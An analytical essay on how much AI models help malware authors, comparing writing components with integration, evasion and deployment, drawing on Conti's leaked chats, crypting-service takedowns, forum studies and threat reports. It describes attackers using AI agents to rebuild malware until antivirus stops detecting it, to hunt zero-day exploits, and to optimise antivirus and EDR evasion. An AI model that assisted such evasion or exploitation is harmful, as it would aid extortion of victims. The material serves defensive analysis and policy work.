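# Where AI helps malware authors most: writing the pieces, or assembling them and evading detection

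## What are the parts of a malware operation, and what counts as uplift?

Malware is software written to spy on, damage or take control of computers against their owners' wishes. Its best-known criminal form is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI models that write code from a plain description have become ordinary software development tools, and AI companies, security firms and governments have argued about how much these models help criminals and with which tasks. A model might help someone write a piece of malware, fit several pieces together, get the result past security software, or run the whole crime. How much it helps with each task affects which requests it should refuse, because a refusal protects nobody if the person asking can quickly get the same thing elsewhere.

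### From idea to payment

Three hypothetical criminals want to make money from ransomware and, as is usual, have no particular victim in mind. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes most such criminals as opportunists who gain access to many organisations and only later decide which are worth extorting.

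The group needs a program that encrypts files. The program will probably also steal passwords and give the group remote control of infected machines. Each of these functions is a component, one working piece of a malicious program. Few of them are unusual in themselves. Backup software also encrypts files, and support technicians routinely control other people's machines remotely.

The next step is integration, which means finding and fixing faults until the separate components run as one reliable program. For example, if the encryption code came from one place and the remote-control code from another, the combined program might crash on some machines and produce keys that do not always unlock the files, which would make victims less likely to pay. The group then has to keep security software from recognising the malware, which is called evasion. It can do this work itself or use a crypter,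 a tool or paid service that disguises an existing malicious program from antivirus software.

The last part is deployment, which means getting the malware onto victims' machines, controlling it there and making money from it. Attackers first find a way in through deceptive emails, stolen passwords or a device that its owner never updated. They then work out how large the company is and reach the rest of its network. Finally, they copy sensitive data, start the encryption, negotiate a ransom, and pass the cryptocurrency through services that obscure its origin. According to the NCSC, many victims notice nothing until the very end.

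The three need not do all of this themselves. A different criminal can supply each function for a fee, an arrangement called cybercrime-as-a-service. In the most common ransomware version, one group supplies the program and a website for managing it, while an "affiliate" obtains the access and carries out the attack. According to the NCSC, the affiliate does most of the work, and competition has reduced the supplier's share of the ransom, which was once about 45%. That share also pays for extras such as the site where affiliates publish stolen data, so the code alone is worth even less. *Ransomware groups business structure*, a chart from the EU police agency Europol, similarly lists developers alongside system administrators, recruiters, legal teams and ransom negotiators, and crypter developers alongside access brokers and money launderers.

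Security researchers often divide an attack differently. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain devised by the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The chain helps defenders see where they can interrupt an attack. It is less useful for distinguishing components from integration and evasion, because most of the work on all three falls under weaponisation. One of the real misuse attempts listed under that stage is a request to add malware encryption to existing code, which involves both a component and integration. Many real requests will be mixed in the same way.

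### Why a disguise wears out and a component does not

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which are features that identify a particular malicious program. Analysts extract them from a sample and send them to customers' machines, where the antivirus compares files against the list. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) works from behaviour on endpoints, which are devices such as laptops and phones. Palo Alto Networks' *What is EDR vs. Antivirus?* draws much the same contrast. According to the security company Sophos, a small program on the device continuously records which processes run, how they use memory, which settings they change and which network connections they open. Analysis software then searches that record for anomalies and known patterns of attack.

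A signature identifies malware by what it looks like, so a version that does the same thing but looks different can go undetected until analysts write a new signature. Changing the appearance helps much less against endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records what programs do. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt many files at some point, and that activity can show up in the record however the program looks.

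Evasion works only briefly against either kind of defence. The group's encryption component will encrypt files about as well next year as it does today, but its disguise works only until a security firm gets a sample and updates its products. After that, any copy on a protected machine may be recognised, and the group has to disguise it again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle in espionage. Spies used a custom toolkit until defenders built signatures for it, then built a new one, so good detection made more work for them.

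In an invented example, a component takes 30 days to write, each new disguise takes 3 days, and security firms catch the program 20 times in a year. The year's work is 30 + (20 × 3) = 90 days. An AI tool that halves the writing time saves 15 days once, while one that halves the disguising time saves 30 days that year and another 30 the next. But if the group would otherwise have paid for a crypter, the disguising tool saves it at most the crypter's fee.

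### Uplift is a comparison

Specialists use "uplift" mainly to mean what an actor achieves with AI beyond what the same actor would achieve with the next best means. For a malware author, the other means are buying a tool, copying leaked or public code, hiring somebody, and searching the web. Showing that a model can write working ransomware therefore doesn't by itself measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Such exercises end when the harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with conventional tools.

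Their remedy is an experiment with three conditions: people with the usual tools but no AI, the AI on its own, and people with the AI. Running the AI alone shows whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. The measure of uplift is then a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

If people without AI complete 2 tasks in 10 and people with AI complete 6, then U = 3. If people without AI complete none, U goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets someone do a task they could not do without it.

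Measured uplift depends on what the people without AI may use. A novice who cannot disguise malware fails every time with only a search engine, so any success with AI counts as uplift. With a modest budget and the address of a competent crypter service, he may succeed nearly as often without AI as with it. Vaccaro and colleagues set the baseline at open documents, search engines and commodity software. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar baseline, "publicly available research or tools", from one AI developer's safety framework, and faults that framework for never saying how much uplift counts as "material". Neither baseline clearly includes the criminal market, and a malware test that leaves it out will overstate uplift.

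*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem differently, by estimating its baseline from threat intelligence and past cases in which attackers made little or no use of AI. Those attackers were already buying tools and services, so the baseline includes the market. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI over the harm without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It applies this definition after the fact to cases its investigators uncovered. Nobody can rerun those cases without the AI, so the size of the uplift is the investigators' judgement.

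Uplift also comes in three kinds, which can occur separately. The first is speed: a skilled programmer can finish in an hour what used to take a day. The second is new ability, where someone who could not have built or run malware at all becomes able to. Rodriguez and colleagues call this "capability uplift". The third is scale, where the same people can attack many more victims. Rodriguez and colleagues group speed and scale together as "throughput uplift", but I separate them here because faster work does not always lead to more attacks. A programmer who saves a day on debugging attacks no more companies if the group is still waiting for someone to sell it access to their networks. Access is then the bottleneck, the step that most limits the whole operation, and easing other steps changes little.

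Murray and colleagues distinguish between more attacks ("volume uplift"), a better chance that each one succeeds ("efficacy uplift"), and the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims ("target uplift"). Speed, ability and scale do not quite capture target uplift. A competent gang might gain a good deal of it even if no novices entered the trade.

### Four positions

People who disagree about AI and malware mostly hold one or more of these views:

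- Code was never scarce, so a machine that writes code adds little.
- The uplift is in integration and evasion: making the pieces work together, and disguising the result again after each detection.
- The uplift is in logistics, fraud and the running of intrusions, more than in the malware.
- Some components, above all exploits, were scarce and no longer are.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums with data up to July 2026, defends in detail the view that code was never scarce. Ready-made scripts are plentiful on the forums, and the study argues that coding "was not a rate limiting step for scale and success". The NCSC had already written that ransomware "is not technically challenging from a coding perspective".

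Part of the evidence that AI helps malware authors evade detection comes from an espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 and connects with the Russian state. The group set up agents, AI models that run in a loop with tools, to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it when they did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", outpace new detections. Evidence from a well-resourced spy service is also a poor guide to what three would-be extortionists could do.

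Hughes and colleagues and Anthropic both put more weight on logistics than on writing code, but they disagree about how much AI has already changed it. In their study of open forums, Hughes and colleagues find that administration and organisation matter more to criminal success than programming. They find AI used mainly in bot farming, approach emails and fraud, and advise policymakers "don't panic". Anthropic judges that the risk is greater across the whole attack than in writing exploits, and reports that lone operators now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Some of this disagreement must come from the evidence each used, since open forums leave out closed groups and larger operators, while Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical.

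An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, often to get in. Anthropic says a shortage of working exploits and skilled operators historically held attackers back. It describes one AI workflow that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, in a month. According to the NCSC, however, an exploit for a critical flaw is usually available on criminal forums less than a week after the maker releases a fix, and enough organisations are slow to install fixes that criminals have little need of zero-days. So the shortage was of exploits for unknown flaws, and most ransomware groups did without them.

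The first two views on the list are compatible, because the view that code was never scarce describes the world before AI, and the view that the uplift is in integration and evasion describes the difference AI makes. In 2021 the three extortionists could have had all the encryption code they wanted and still have lost weeks of every year to crashes and disguises that no longer worked. If a model reduced that lost time, both views would be true. The abundance of components even gives the second view some support. If copying an encryption routine took almost no effort, then having a model write one provides almost no uplift, and any uplift must come from elsewhere.

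The conclusion that a machine that writes code adds little follows only if integration and evasion were also easy to obtain without AI. There is some reason to think they were, since ransomware as a service delivers a finished program and a crypter renews its disguise. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about how good those services were and who could get them.

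## Was writing the code ever the bottleneck?

Long before ChatGPT, criminals could buy help with nearly every part of a malware operation. But that help could still have been too expensive, unreliable or hard to find for most criminals who wanted it. Better evidence of whether code was plentiful comes from the prices criminals charged each other, and from the wages and working days of one large ransomware gang whose internal messages leaked in 2022.

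### What a criminal could buy

According to Hughes and colleagues, a small number of skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s wrote their own tools and broke into networks themselves. The web brought in many more people during the 1990s, and beginners ran other people's programs without understanding much about them. These programs were hard to use, so a second market developed to help customers configure and run them. Sellers then found that they earned more by providing the program and the help together, which became cybercrime-as-a-service.

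So people who already had a program would still pay someone to get it working. That supports the view that components were the easy part, and suggests that integration and daily operation were hard enough to be worth paying for, at least until the services took over much of that work too. According to Hughes and colleagues, a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill could eventually run some kinds of cybercrime.

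Ready-made tools are still a large business. On January 29, 2025, American and Dutch authorities seized 39 domains belonging to a Pakistan-based network of marketplaces for hacking and fraud tools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cybercrime websites selling hacking tools to transnational organized crime groups seized*. The department has also seized websites that gave criminals access to LummaC2, which steals information from infected computers, while Microsoft took legal action against 2,300 more domains. Until then, people who wanted a program of this kind could buy one instead of writing it.

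A separate trade helps malware stay undetected. Crypting services disguise a customer's program, and counter-antivirus services run the disguised file through commercial antivirus products and report which ones raise an alarm. The public website VirusTotal also checks uploaded files with many virus scanners, but it keeps every file, so a criminal who uploaded a new program there would be giving defenders a sample. heise online's *Operation Endgame* explains that customers paid the criminal service AVCheck to check their files discreetly.

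On May 27, 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities closed AVCheck, one of the largest services of its kind, along with several crypting sites. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, and crypting services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many times the customer wanted to test the malware. In a court filing, the FBI linked one of the sites to the criminals behind Ryuk, a major ransomware family, and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices. One person directly involved in developing Ryuk had accounts at several crypting and testing services.

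The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls a good testing service "essential for carrying out malware attacks". In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, Douglas Williams, the FBI agent in charge in Houston, says that criminals "don't just create malware; they perfect it". Police and prosecutors had investigated criminals who used these services, but they were also announcing that they had closed the services, which gave them a reason to stress how much the services mattered.

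Their statements are good evidence that malware authors repeatedly have to deal with antivirus software, but much weaker evidence that help with it was hard to get. Ransomware also needs encryption, and nobody had trouble obtaining that. A trade that lasted more than ten years, with prices starting at $15, was open to almost anyone who knew where to look. The American prosecutor, Nicholas Ganjei, said there was now "one less provider", which implies others remained.

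The closure could help settle the matter. A sharp and lasting fall in attacks afterwards would suggest that testing and disguise were a bottleneck, but the official announcements came out within days of the seizure, too early to show one. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reported that in January 2026, more than seven months after the seizure, Dutch police arrested a man suspected of running AVCheck. The arrest doesn't show whether the service's customers had moved to a competitor.

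The price range also doesn't show how good the cheap services were. A $15 disguise might have worked for a month or failed the same afternoon. The Ryuk developer's several accounts suggest that experienced criminals, at least, did not rely on a single supplier.

### What Conti's employees did all day

Conti was a Russian-speaking ransomware group that attacked at least 700 organisations, mostly large companies, after it appeared in 2020. It declared its support for the Russian government on February 25, 2022, at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two days later somebody, probably a Ukrainian researcher, began leaking its internal chats, which ran to hundreds of thousands of messages. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) warns that some messages are missing or encrypted and that machine translation fails on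 much of the slang. The chats are still unusually good evidence, because members wrote them to get their daily work done, not to impress outsiders.

The group had departments, managers and a payroll. The table matches its main teams to the parts of a malware operation.

| Team | Work | Part of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | Write and maintain the malware and the software on its control servers; make different technologies work together | Components and integration |
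| Reverse engineers | Take other people's programs apart to learn how they work | Components |
| Crypters | Disguise the malware | Evasion |
| Testers | Check the malware against security products | Evasion |
| System administrators | Set up and maintain servers and domains | Deployment |
| Hackers | Spread from one infected machine through a company's network | Deployment |
| Researchers and negotiators | Estimate what a victim can pay and bargain over the ransom | Deployment |

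KELA (2022), a threat intelligence company, also lists crypters as a separate team. Krebs (2022), a security journalist who read the chats day by day, says the testers disguised the malware. The difference matters little, since Check Point Research found that crypters and testers worked closely together. Conti had no team that did only integration. Its coders did it along with everything else they built, so the chats contain no separate price for it.

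On July 18, 2021, Conti employed 62 people, most of them low-level coders and testers, according to a manager called Mango. Twelve days later it had 87 on salary. These figures seem to count against the view that code was never scarce, because a gang that could get all the code it wanted should not need dozens of programmers.

Much of the work at Conti was upkeep. Its coders looked after several families of malware, the control panels and the server software, and Krebs describes dozens of people testing, maintaining and expanding this infrastructure around the clock. A group that can easily obtain a program may still need a large staff to keep it running.

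The upkeep included evading detection, a job that a manager called Bentley explained to a new employee. The employee would collect a finished file, check it, pass it to the person who disguised it, test the disguised version, report any problems and release it to the partner who would use it. He would have to repeat the tests about every four hours, because Microsoft updated the antivirus software built into Windows that often. Bentley called the work "generally not difficult, but monotonous".

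Evasion at Conti therefore took a lot of labour, but the testers did not need much skill. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, so a tester cost $12,000 to $24,000 a year. An AI tool that did all of a tester's work would have saved Conti about that much per tester, minus the cost of running the tool. Conti also needed copies of the security products to test against. The makers were unwilling to sell to the group, and in at least one case it paid a middleman a large premium to buy a copy. A model that only rewrites code would not have helped Conti obtain these products.

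Conti's technical staff also cost little compared with the gang's likely income. If all 62 employees had earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, the payroll would have been between $744,000 and about $1.5 million a year. Conti was widely believed to be a continuation of Ryuk, which according to the FBI took more than $61 million in ransoms in its first year. Wages would be 1.2% to 2.4% of that income. Mango said that good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month, but even if all 62 employees had earned $10,000, the share would be only about 12%. The comparison is rough because the income and payroll come from different years, and it leaves out servers, bonuses and the money that the leaders and outside partners kept. But a gang with that much income could have paid far more for programmers if a lack of code had been limiting its earnings.

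Negotiators instead received 0.5% to 1% of each ransom, so a single $1 million payment earned a negotiator $5,000 to $10,000, as much as a well-paid coder made in a month. Commission is a common way to pay people who close deals, so it does not prove that negotiators were harder to replace. It does suggest that Conti's leaders thought extra effort in negotiation brought in extra money.

The group's expansion plans also suggest that writing code wasn't the bottleneck. In May 2021 its leader, known as Stern, wanted to hire 100 more people to work with the malware, most of them for the hacking teams, which turned a first foothold into control of a whole network.

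The best evidence on the other side is Conti's trouble recruiting. Krebs found that it struggled to keep a steady number of programmers, testers and administrators, because people left over the dull work and long hours. Check Point Research describes recruiters buying unauthorised access to a Russian job site's CV database and then complaining about how many of the candidates were unsuitable. Coders who brought in a colleague received a bonus equal to the newcomer's second monthly salary.

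The shortage was real, but it had little to do with how hard the code was to write. Conti could not advertise these jobs openly on ordinary recruitment sites, it paid most people badly, and it fined coders who underperformed. It also hired some programmers who did not know they were working for criminals. One of them, who wrote the server software for a notorious piece of malware, believed he was working on a system for analysing advertisements. Stern said a coder might build one module without understanding the whole project. Stern could divide the work this way because many components looked like ordinary software.

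With an AI model, Conti would have needed to recruit fewer people who might ask for a pay rise or gossip in the chat room. The gang several times dismissed many of its employees after security breaches, so having fewer of them might have been worth more than the wages saved.

Conti was losing money through poor administration. Several times a week, someone wrote that bills for servers, domains or subscriptions were overdue. In September 2020 an employee, Carter, reported that nobody had paid for an important domain and that the group had probably lost its infected machines as a result. Krebs says this happened "time and time again", and that each lost machine was a possible source of ransom. Mango complained that colleagues sometimes left victims waiting half a day for a reply, which made the group's partners nervous.

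Chats are likely to make such failures look more important than they were. People complain angrily about an unpaid bill, but a programmer may spend three days on a fault without writing about it. Still, keeping track of when bills were due could have prevented these losses, and improving the malware would not have.

### Who says which step was scarce

Hughes and colleagues come closest to answering this question directly. They conclude that coding did not limit the scale or success of cybercrime. The University of Edinburgh announced in May 2026 that their paper had passed peer review for a workshop on the economics of information security, but the reviewers cannot have seen all of its 2026 data, which run to July. The three are academics at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde with no security product to sell, but they openly criticize the excitement around AI and describe their own work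 as "a critical paper".

Hughes and colleagues' claim about coding needs careful handling because they make it in an aside, introduced with "we argue". All the forum threads they analysed began in November 2022 or later, so the threads can show how criminals have used AI since ChatGPT but can't directly show what held them back before it. For that, Hughes and colleagues rely on earlier research into criminal markets, which found that most of the trade reuses old scripts and that the hard part of growing a criminal business is the dull work of administration, customer service and turning the proceeds into usable money.

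They also exclude organised crime groups and states, which makes Conti a useful check. Conti was a far larger and more professional organisation than those on the open forums, but its staff spent their time on much the same dull work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose view of ransomware comes from attacks on British organisations, also judged in 2023 that the coding was not technically challenging.

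Hughes and colleagues borrow a model of criminal innovation that separates barriers to entry, such as missing skills, from the bottlenecks that stop a working business from growing. Coding could be a barrier to entry for one person without being a bottleneck for the trade. If none of the three hypothetical extortionists could program, they could not start with their own ransomware, but joining a ransomware service would remove that barrier. After that, writing more code would not bring them more victims. They would need access to more companies and the time to deal with them.

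The distinction also limits what the prices and the Conti chats can establish, because both come from people already in the trade. They include no record of people who gave up because they could not program and did not know where to rent what they needed.

*Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026), published jointly by the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service and the police, describes a "criminal supply chain" of offenders, resources and services that support one another. It calls AI a catalyst that makes attacks faster and more numerous, but does not single out any step in the chain. The measures that prosecutors and police propose suggest where they think the chain is weak. They want to trace cryptocurrency early, seize criminal assets, and make hosting companies check who their customers are. None of these measures targets the writing of malware. However, prosecutors have to choose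 targets they can reach, and a Dutch hosting company is easier to reach than a programmer in Russia.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security writer, was more alarmed. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), he called it "scary" that a criminal had used an AI model against at least 17 organisations, and judged this a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. His opinion carries weight, but he was commenting on a report by Anthropic and offered no evidence of his own, so the two should not count as independent evidence. He also did not say which step the model had made easier.

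In this case, the criminal copied the victims' data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. He did not encrypt anything, so a shortage of encryption code, the best-known component of ransomware, could not have stopped him. He needed a way into the networks, an idea of which data would hurt the victims if published, and a sense of how much each victim could afford. According to Anthropic, the model helped with all three.

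### Shared tools wear out

One objection to the view that code was never scarce is that freely available code soon becomes useless. Security companies will quickly obtain a program that thousands of criminals use, and their products will then detect it everywhere. A group with its own program might stay undetected for much longer. If so, criminals lacked new code, even though old code was plentiful.

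There is some evidence for this. Hughes and colleagues report that sellers on the forums give away tools that no longer work well enough to sell. A free tool may be free because defenders already know it. Conti also wrote its own encryption program in 2020, although some of its partners were already using a competitor's ransomware, Maze. Its reverse engineers took Maze apart to help with the work, and did the same with another group's program for loading malware onto infected machines.

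Reusing code can also help investigators. In October 2020 a senior Conti member known as Professor read a security company's analysis of Ryuk and recognised one of his own scripts in it. Anyone who noticed the same script in attacks by both groups would have had a reason to connect the groups.

But even after writing its own malware, Conti had to keep disguising it to avoid detection, and its testers still checked every four hours. Every attack gives defenders another chance to obtain a sample, and Conti had 700 victims. New code therefore stays useful longest when its owner rarely uses it, which suits an espionage service with twenty chosen targets much better than a gang that attacks whoever it can reach. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used a custom toolkit, but it also had to keep rebuilding it.

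The objection also changes the likely purpose of new code. File encryption was already well understood when Conti studied Maze. A criminal who wants a new version of a component he could copy for free probably wants one that security software does not yet detect. His request to an AI model would look like a request for a component, but the result would help him evade detection.

Instead of writing new code, a malware author could pay to disguise an existing program, which cost between $15 and $1,000 in 2025. That price is a fair guide to what new code is worth to him against software that detects malware by its appearance. It is a poorer guide when the victim uses endpoint detection and response, which monitors behavior, because new code might change some of the program's behavior and a disguise does not.

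### Exploits were scarce, but not everyone needed them

Exploits are a more serious problem for the claim that code was never scarce. Criminals can copy an encryption routine from many places, but they cannot copy an exploit for a flaw that nobody has found.

Hughes and colleagues agree with Anthropic on this point, although they disagree about much else. They write that new kinds of exploit come mostly from universities, security companies and governments, and rarely if ever from the criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Anthropic sees exploits and skilled operators as the two things attackers used to lack, and now believes that AI is making both easier to get.

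Its main evidence on exploits comes from a group tracked as GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries.

GTG-10007 set up AI agents to look for flaws in the software of network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers. The agents studied the software, proposed possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried it on the group's own copies of the product. They recorded what they learned and kept working while the operators were away. This work yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

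Anthropic uses the word "possible", and it confirmed some parts of the case more fully than others. In separate research on a major security product, the group found several previously unknown flaws and validated them in its own laboratory. The same research produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and Anthropic saw the group try to use exploits against appliances of those kinds at government organisations. Anthropic does not mention any manufacturer confirming the flaws, or say that any of the dozen or so findings led to a successful break-in. The group got into an education company and a retailer, but Anthropic does not say how, only that the operators' hands-on intrusions followed either from the automated exploitation or from weak and stolen passwords and exposed control panels.

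The size of the uplift is just as uncertain, because we don't know how many flaws the group would have found without AI. If only a quarter of its twelve findings were real, it would still have found three new flaws in a month. But its members were computing students with some experience of the security industry, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up capable researchers than that it makes beginners capable.

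Anthropic's report also describes a smaller case where the evidence is firmer in one respect, because the exploit worked outside the laboratory. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist, tracked as GTG-50029, was attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. He used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and it gave him administrator access to at least four victims' sites. Anthropic is again the only source, and it does not say how skilled he already was. Still, he was a lone activist, whereas new exploits used to come from governments and security companies.

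How much this matters depends on whether attackers needed new exploits. According to the same report, most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, began with compromised credentials. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. This took patience and computing power, but no previously unknown flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre had observed that ransomware groups had little need of such flaws either.

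New exploits are most useful against organisations that have fixed the known flaws and protected their passwords. A gang that had attacked only careless companies could use them to attack careful ones, which Murray and colleagues would count as target uplift. Careless companies may also become easier to attack as they adopt AI systems. Ben Collier, one of the academics who doubt that coding was ever the limit, told the University of Edinburgh that he is more worried for now about the badly protected AI systems that businesses and ordinary people are starting to use. He expects criminals to be able to attack these systems with little effort or skill.

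## What do criminals say about AI on their own forums?

Conti's leaked chats end months before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show what criminals did once they had AI models. Some of that is visible on underground forums, websites where people sell stolen data and tools, ask each other for help, and argue. Some forums let anyone join, while others require an invitation or vet applicants. Members use invented names and often have something to sell or a reputation to build, so their posts need more caution than a Conti employee's message about an unpaid bill.

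### The largest study

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They searched it for keywords and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. The keywords included product names such as Claude and Copilot, and ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". After dropping threads that began before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, running to December 10, 2025. Many of these probably had little to do with AI, since even a question about a phone model would have matched.

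Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across subjects. An AI model running on their own computers picked out the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI model and paying little attention to the code it writes. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

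The same AI model labelled 95,292 threads, or 97.3%, as "other". Every other label concerned vibe coding or "vibe hacking", so a thread about using ChatGPT to write to romance-scam victims belonged under "other", as did a thread about phones. The figure therefore doesn't show that 97.3% of criminals' conversations about AI come to nothing, or that 97.3% of criminals don't use it. When the researchers checked, about eight in ten of the threads the model had picked out were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The random samples also contained uses of AI that the model's selection had missed completely, and these were far more common.

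The model labeled 106 threads, about 0.1%, as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier. This would have been a rough count of criminals reporting a new ability, but the labels were too unreliable for the figure to be used, and Hughes and colleagues do not use it. The researchers base their conclusions on reading the threads, so they can describe the kinds of use they saw but cannot estimate how many criminals use AI or how many it has helped.

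### Help for people who can already code

In the forum threads studied, people mostly used AI as a substitute for searching the web for an error message or looking up a command on a reference sheet. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts for listing his emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Much of the praise came from people describing their legitimate jobs or hobbies. Those who used AI for malware or other criminal software reported the same general help, but they spent some of the time they saved checking the output.

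Beginners gained much less. More experienced members kept telling them to learn to understand code first, because otherwise they would not know which part had broken or what to ask the model to fix. Beginners could also download ready-made scripts, which were usually more useful than new code they could not repair. A lack of coding skill may still keep some people out of the trade, but Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had helped many of them enter it.

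In 2023, researchers at the security company Sophos read four well-known criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*. On the two forums with less skilled members, people shared simple AI-written malware, but beginners often could not get past the models' refusals or understand the errors in the code. On Exploit and XSS, two Russian-language forums with more professional members, people speculated about AI more and tried it less. About a year later, the follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, found no evidence that criminals were using AI to develop new malware or exploits, though some users said ChatGPT and Copilot were good for troubleshooting and for translating code between programming languages.

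*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses a different archive, held by Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. Flare searched its collection for discussions of malicious AI between January and July 2025 and found 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 of them, with 2,264 messages from 21 forums, some of which vet their members. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, only a small set of these threads dealt with malware, and participants stressed that it took expertise to turn AI-written snippets into a working program and deliver it to victims.

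Hughes and colleagues consider the help with code modest because it is generic and has little to do with crime. But integration is mostly generic programming. A crash in ransomware may have the same cause as a crash in payroll software, and a developer would look for it the same way. A criminal who says that AI helps him find errors is therefore reporting help with integration, even if he never mentions malware. The forums suggest that skilled people save some time this way. They can't show how much, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people are very bad at estimating changes in their own productivity.

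### Claims about evasion

Forum members often argue about whether AI can hide malware, but their posts contain almost no evidence that anyone has used it that way. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model making it harder to detect remote access trojans, the programs that give attackers control of a machine.

In a forum exchange from early 2025, a user posted a tutorial on getting an AI model to rework a free tool for disguising malware, which antivirus software already recognised. A second user replied that if this was how people made the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. The exchange illustrates criminals' scepticism, but it is weak evidence about whether the reworked tool evaded detection, because the first user wrote only that the result "should" get past the antivirus and the second did not say he had tested it.

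Sophos collected two claims of success. In 2023 a user said he had used AI to write a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types, and that no scanner on VirusTotal had detected it. Uploading it there would also have given defenders a copy. The second claim is in Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers the first months of 2026. The administrator of a forum called ReadTheManual described a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software and endpoint detection and response, and said he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the code and "optimize" the evasion.

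Sophos did not test the tool. It noticed that the post matched, almost word for word, one that had appeared on X the day before under another name, so the administrator may have written neither the tool nor the claim. If the claim is true, someone used AI to improve an existing disguising tool. That would support the view that AI helps most with evasion, but it wouldn't show whether AI helps beginners.

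Forum users also see a risk in asking for this kind of help. One member of Exploit worried in 2023 that AI-written code might be easier to detect. Another wondered whether Microsoft was using the code people generated to improve its antivirus, and said he would only touch the technology "with heavy gloves". He had no evidence, but the worry makes sense, because anyone who asks a company's model to help disguise malware sends the code to that company's servers. Criminals can avoid this by running a model on their own machines, but the users Hughes and colleagues studied found such models slower and much less capable.

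### Hiding a bot is different from hiding malware

The University of Edinburgh's 2026 press release *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reported that criminals had used AI most successfully for "hiding patterns" that defenders can often detect. In the paper itself, Hughes and colleagues describe this success in running social media bots, filling search results with spam pages, and romance scams. The phrase does not refer to hiding malware from antivirus software, which also looks for patterns.

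Online platforms look for signs that a machine is running an account, such as posts that arrive too regularly or repeat the same wording. Criminals had for years practised pattern hiding, which means making automated activity look human enough to avoid a ban, and AI made it easier to vary their wording. For example, people who made money from advertising on spam websites used AI to fill hundreds of pages with text that search engines would not immediately demote. They still reported doing a lot of editing and supervision by hand.

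We have little reason to expect AI to help malware authors as much as it helps spammers. Language models are very good at rewording text, which is much of what a spammer needs. Malware has to keep working after its code is changed, and rewording the code does little to evade endpoint detection and response. Failure also matters less to a spammer, who can usually open a new account when one is banned.

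Dupont expects scams to benefit from AI sooner than malware writing. He told Help Net Security that AI-enabled scams offer easier profits and that individuals have less AI-based protection than organisations do. He called his assessment "very uncertain".

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of AI products and related terms on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. Their sample was 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026. They found 1,102 matches (0.30%), of which 682 were in the hacking community, where people discuss malware and break-ins, three in the community about defrauding banks, and five in the one about money laundering. They conclude that criminals are taking up AI in the technical preparation for fraud and hardly at all in carrying it out and collecting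 the money.

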